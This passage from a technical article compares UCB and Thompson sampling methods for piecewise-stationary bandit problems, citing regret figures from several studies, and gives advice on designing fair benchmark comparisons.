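| Sliding window | 0.099 | 0.130 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| Discounting | 0.097 | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| Detecting or inferring switches | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.119 |

UCB had less regret in every pair, but the difference was smallest in the last row, which compares GLR-klUCB with the global version of Change-Point Thompson Sampling. Full-history Thompson sampling had an average regret of 0.222 overall, so forgetting made a larger difference than the choice between UCB and Thompson sampling.

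The choice of posterior also affected regret. Windowed Thompson sampling had an overall regret of 0.133 with a Beta posterior and 0.214 with a normal one. This difference is more than twice the difference between windowed UCB and the Beta version.

Gulati and colleagues wrote their own implementations, used each method's recommended settings and did no tuning on the test problems. They point out that the methods' inventors may have tuned some methods more than others during development. The averages also include results under smooth drift, so they don't measure performance under switches alone.

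In most of these results, Thompson sampling did better when switches were thousands of rounds apart, as in the tests by Qi and colleagues and by Fiandri and colleagues. Optimism did better when switches were much closer together, as in Gulati and colleagues' global switching problems, where a switch occurred on average every 50 rounds with 4 arms and every 400 with 32 arms. This pattern agrees with the idea that optimistic methods do better early on. But the studies also differed in their bounds and memory lengths. Mellor and Shapiro's drift test is an exception to the pattern, because Thompson sampling did better there even though the means changed every round.

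### How settings change the ranking

The ranking of UCB methods can change with the length of the run, even when they all use the same type of bound. In *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues gave all the UCB methods the KL-UCB index. In a 5,000-round version of their problem where every arm changed at each of four switches, full-history KL-UCB had the least regret, at 162, against 182 for the windowed version and 209 for GLR-klUCB. When they stretched the same pattern to 20,000 rounds, the order reversed, with regret of 443 for GLR-klUCB, 457 for the windowed version and 541 for full-history KL-UCB.

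A player who knew the switch times and restarted at each one had a regret of only 95 in the longer game. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing when the switches happened, and no choice of index can fully make up for that.

Forgetting old rewards could also increase regret. On the random problems where full-history KL-UCB had a regret of 515, adding a window raised it to 826 and discounting raised it to 1,022. Besson and colleagues note that the best arm never changed in some of these problems. The windowed and discounted players also knew the number of switches, but this did not make up for the data they discarded.

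### Running a fair comparison

Both players need the same belief model if a comparison is to isolate their choice rules. One simple design uses four players, two that keep a sliding window and two that keep run-length probabilities. In each pair, one player chooses using a quantile of its beliefs and the other using a random draw from them. Comparing players within a pair shows the effect of the choice rule, and comparing the pairs shows the effect of the belief model. The players' beliefs will still diverge during the game, because each player sees rewards only from the arms it pulls.

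Giving each method its own recommended memory length can undermine such a test. Gulati and colleagues' global switching problems have 4 arms and about 50 expected switches in 2,500 rounds. For these problems, Garivier and Moulines's formula for a known number of switches would give a window of about 40 rounds, while the formula that Fiandri and colleagues used would give about 560. If the two methods used different formulas, the result would mostly reflect the difference in memory length.

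Two methods with the same memory may still not be equally well tuned, because one that explores less may need a different window. To compare the methods in practice, an experimenter should tune each one separately, trying the same number of settings on the same practice problems, and then test them on new problems. If the optimistic method's quantile is adjustable, the width of the posterior in Thompson sampling should be too. Both methods should also be given the same information about the switching rate and the number of rounds.

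The test should cover several switching rates, from none to one every few dozen rounds, and report results separately for each, because an average over all of them depends on how many problems of each kind the experimenter included. Comparison with a player that uses its full history shows whether forgetting helped, and comparison with one that restarts at the true switch times shows how much improvement is still possible.

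Finally, results should include the spread across runs. In a test by Besson and colleagues with 10,000 rounds and one arm changing at each switch, GLR-klUCB had an average regret of 290 with a standard deviation of 59, and windowed KL-UCB had 298 with a standard deviation of 29. The averages are close, but a player who wants to avoid very bad runs would prefer windowed KL-UCB. With 1,000 independent runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is about 2, so the difference of 8 is probably real. With 50 runs, the number Fiandri and colleagues used, the standard error would be about 9, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

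Giving every player the same rewards reduces this noise. Gulati and colleagues fixed each arm's reward for every round in advance, so two players who pulled the same arm in the same round received the same reward. Their 4,500 runs used only 606 different patterns of means, and repeated runs on one pattern provide little evidence of how a method would do on another. An experimenter with a limited number of runs therefore learns more by trying new switching patterns than by repeating the same few.
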